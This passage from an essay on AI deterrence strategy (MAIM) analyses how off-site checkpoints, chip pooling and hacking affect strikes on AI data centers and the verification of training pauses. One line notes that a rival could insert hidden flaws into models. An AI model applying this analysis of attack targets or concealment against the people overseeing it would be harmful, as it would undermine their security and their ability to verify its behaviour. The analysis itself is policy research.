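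A government could shorten the delay by pooling the surviving chips. In the model, the government gives the leading company 90 percent of the country's remaining AI chips and of those built later, and the company uses them only for research and development. This almost cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centers and factories. After a milder attack, the leading company could end up with more computing power than it would have had without the attack. For instance, if a company had 20 percent of its country's chips and an attack destroyed 70 percent of the total, receiving 90 percent of the remainder would give it 27 percent of the original total.

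A surviving checkpoint could make a large difference with pooling, because the company could continue the interrupted run as soon as it had connected enough chips, instead of starting again. This is an inference from how checkpoints work, since Choussat's model covers national computing power and does not track individual training runs.

The estimate of one to five years depends on several uncertain assumptions:

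- **Rebuilding.** The country keeps building data centers as planned. Choussat expects that attacks would frighten investors and insurers, so the government might have to pay. If it did not, the delay would be longer.
- **Research.** The model relies on forecasts of how quickly algorithms improve and how much AI systems speed up their own development. If progress were slower than forecast, rebuilding might take longer to bring the country back to its target.
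- **Targets.** The results depend on the share of chips destroyed, but the model does not show whether an attacker could destroy that many. Choussat expects that this would require hitting several dozen sites in a nuclear-armed country, which would be extremely difficult, especially for China.
- **Other damage.** The model covers only attacks on computing hardware and the factories that supply it. Deaths among researchers or a wider war could cause further delays.

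These limits make the exact number of years doubtful, but they have little effect on the comparison with lost progress. Even if the delay were only three months, it would be more than 2,000 times the average loss with hourly copies.

According to the model, a strike on a developer with one large cluster works mainly by destroying capacity. But a country with many clusters would lose only part of its capacity if one site were destroyed, and the new chips arriving each month would soon make up for the loss. If an off-site copy also saves the training run, an attack on a single site may achieve very little.

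### When a surviving copy changes the outcome

A surviving copy helps most when a run is nearly finished and other chips are available. The table uses the earlier formula for delay to show how much a strike would delay the end of an invented 90-day run.

| Day of the strike | Replacement cluster | Delay with an hourly off-site copy | Delay with no off-site copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | Same speed, ready in 3 days | 3 days | 88 days |
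| 85 | One-tenth of the speed, ready in 3 days | 48 days | 898 days |
| 85 | Same speed, ready in 2 years | 730 days | 815 days |
| 10 | Same speed, ready in 2 years | 730 days | 740 days |

A late checkpoint can save the developer most of the training time on the small replacement cluster. With the copy, the developer can finish the last five days of training in 50 days on one-tenth of the original computing power. Without it, training the model would take 900 days, and the developer would do better to wait for a larger cluster.

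A spare cluster is rarely idle, though, so moving the run there would interrupt other research or the service to customers. The country would still lose some computing capacity, but the surviving checkpoint lets the developer choose which work to give up.

If the developer has only one large cluster and cannot replace it for years, the checkpoint makes little difference. After two years, the saved model might also be out of date, and starting again with better chips and algorithms could be faster than resuming the old run. The developer might still use the old model to produce training data or help with research, but would gain less than the 85 days in the table.

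China might be closer to this situation than the United States because it has fewer AI chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, predicts that China will concentrate its computing power in clusters of 100,000 chips or more so that at least one developer can compete with American laboratories. This concentration would speed up development of the leading Chinese model but leave fewer chips to move it to if its cluster were destroyed. A government that had already pooled most of its chips would also gain less from pooling the chips that survived an attack.

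A finished model is even harder to remove, because running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. At 2 bytes per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters fits in the memory of 15 Nvidia H200 chips, although serving many users takes more. If a copy of the weights exists elsewhere, the developer keeps the model even if the training cluster is destroyed after the run ends.

This affects the main red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose, an intelligence recursion, because a recursion would begin with AI systems that already exist. They say most projections have a recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence, which would give a rival time to intervene. MIRI thinks it could happen too quickly for that, and describes a response at this stage as the latest possible. Even a timely attack would not destroy weights, software or discoveries that the developer had copied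 elsewhere, but it could slow the recursion by leaving fewer chips to run AI researchers.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a game-theoretic study of AI agreements, argues that as computing power grows, a rival has less time to respond usefully to a violation. A surviving copy adds to this problem. If the rival waits for clear evidence, the model may already be finished, and an attack on the cluster that trained it would come too late.

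### Do off-site copies make attacks less likely?

Off-site copies reduce the benefit of a small attack, the kind a government is most likely to consider. Choussat argues that a strike would be more plausible if it needed to hit only a few data centers, because the attacker could present it as limited and offer to negotiate. If the other side can resume training elsewhere within days, some governments might decide such a strike is not worth the risk of war.

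The developer's government would also have less reason to panic. If months of work existed only in one building, the government might rush to finish the training run or attack first when it feared a strike. With a recent copy elsewhere, it could wait. Both effects would make a crisis more stable, but they are inferred from incentives, and no real confrontation over AI has tested them.

A determined attacker might instead widen its targets to include backup sites, spare clusters and chip factories. Backup sites would probably be the least attractive of these because they are cheap to add and hard to find, whereas chips and factories are expensive, visible and slow to replace. Delaney also lists more extreme possibilities, including assassinations of leading researchers and high-altitude nuclear explosions that would damage electronics over a huge area. If copies make a small strike pointless,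 attackers could turn to more destructive ones.

A hacker with the right access could also alter or delete copies that no missile could reach. Delaney points out that China might insert hidden flaws into American models, or claim to have done so. The claim alone could stop the United States from trusting its models for military use. It would also cast doubt on every checkpoint saved since the supposed attack, and the developer might have to spend months checking them or return to a much older one.

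A shift from missiles to hacking would probably reduce the risk of war, but not remove it. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. *Against racing to AGI* warns that better protection against hacking could leave missiles as the only threat. Delaney therefore suggests that people who favor MAIM should not want developers to reach the highest level of cybersecurity.

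Stricter cybersecurity could also make missile strikes more effective, though none of these papers discusses this. A developer that followed the strictest limits on outgoing data would be harder to hack, but its off-site copies would be older, so a strike would erase more progress.

Off-site copies may be less stabilizing than a comparison with nuclear deterrence suggests. Wildeford and Delaney include the ability to retaliate after a first strike among the conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. Weapons that can survive an attack discourage it. MAIM, by contrast, requires AI projects to remain vulnerable so that states hesitate to race. Off-site copies can therefore make a strike less likely but a race more likely. Whether that is an improvement depends on how dangerous one thinks a strike and a race would be.

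Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. An underground training cluster might count as one, but an off-site checkpoint probably would not. Developers have ordinary reasons to keep copies elsewhere, such as fires and administrative mistakes, so a rival could hardly demand that they leave months of work in one building.

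### What a rival can observe

A rival can see a large cluster from space but not whether copies of its checkpoints are stored off-site, so it may not know whether a strike would erase an hour of training or three months. If it wrongly assumes that there are no copies, it may attack for very little gain. Wrongly assuming that good copies exist could lead it to overlook a developer whose whole run is at risk, though this would at least avoid a strike.

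A developer that wants to discourage an attack should therefore make it known that it has copies but keep their locations secret. It could prove that it has them by moving a run to a second site and resuming from an off-site checkpoint in front of trusted observers. This would show that recovery worked that day, but not that the copies remained recent or safe. Some governments might prefer to reveal nothing. CSIS expects China to conceal both its strengths and its weaknesses in AI so that the United States cannot predict its progress.

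Copies also affect agreements to stop training. A state can accept a pause more easily if it can save the model, use the cluster for other work and resume training if the agreement ends. But a state that breaks the agreement can also resume from the saved model, so it needs less time to finish in secret. Delaney says the long-term stability of MAIM depends on whether states can verify that nobody is doing this.

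AI chips would be much easier to monitor than copies of a model. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest verifying the location of chips and having AI systems help inspect data centers. These inspections could reveal that a large cluster had resumed training, but they couldn't prove that a state had deleted every copy of a model that fits on a few drives. An agreement would have to account for hidden checkpoints and control the computing power needed to use them.
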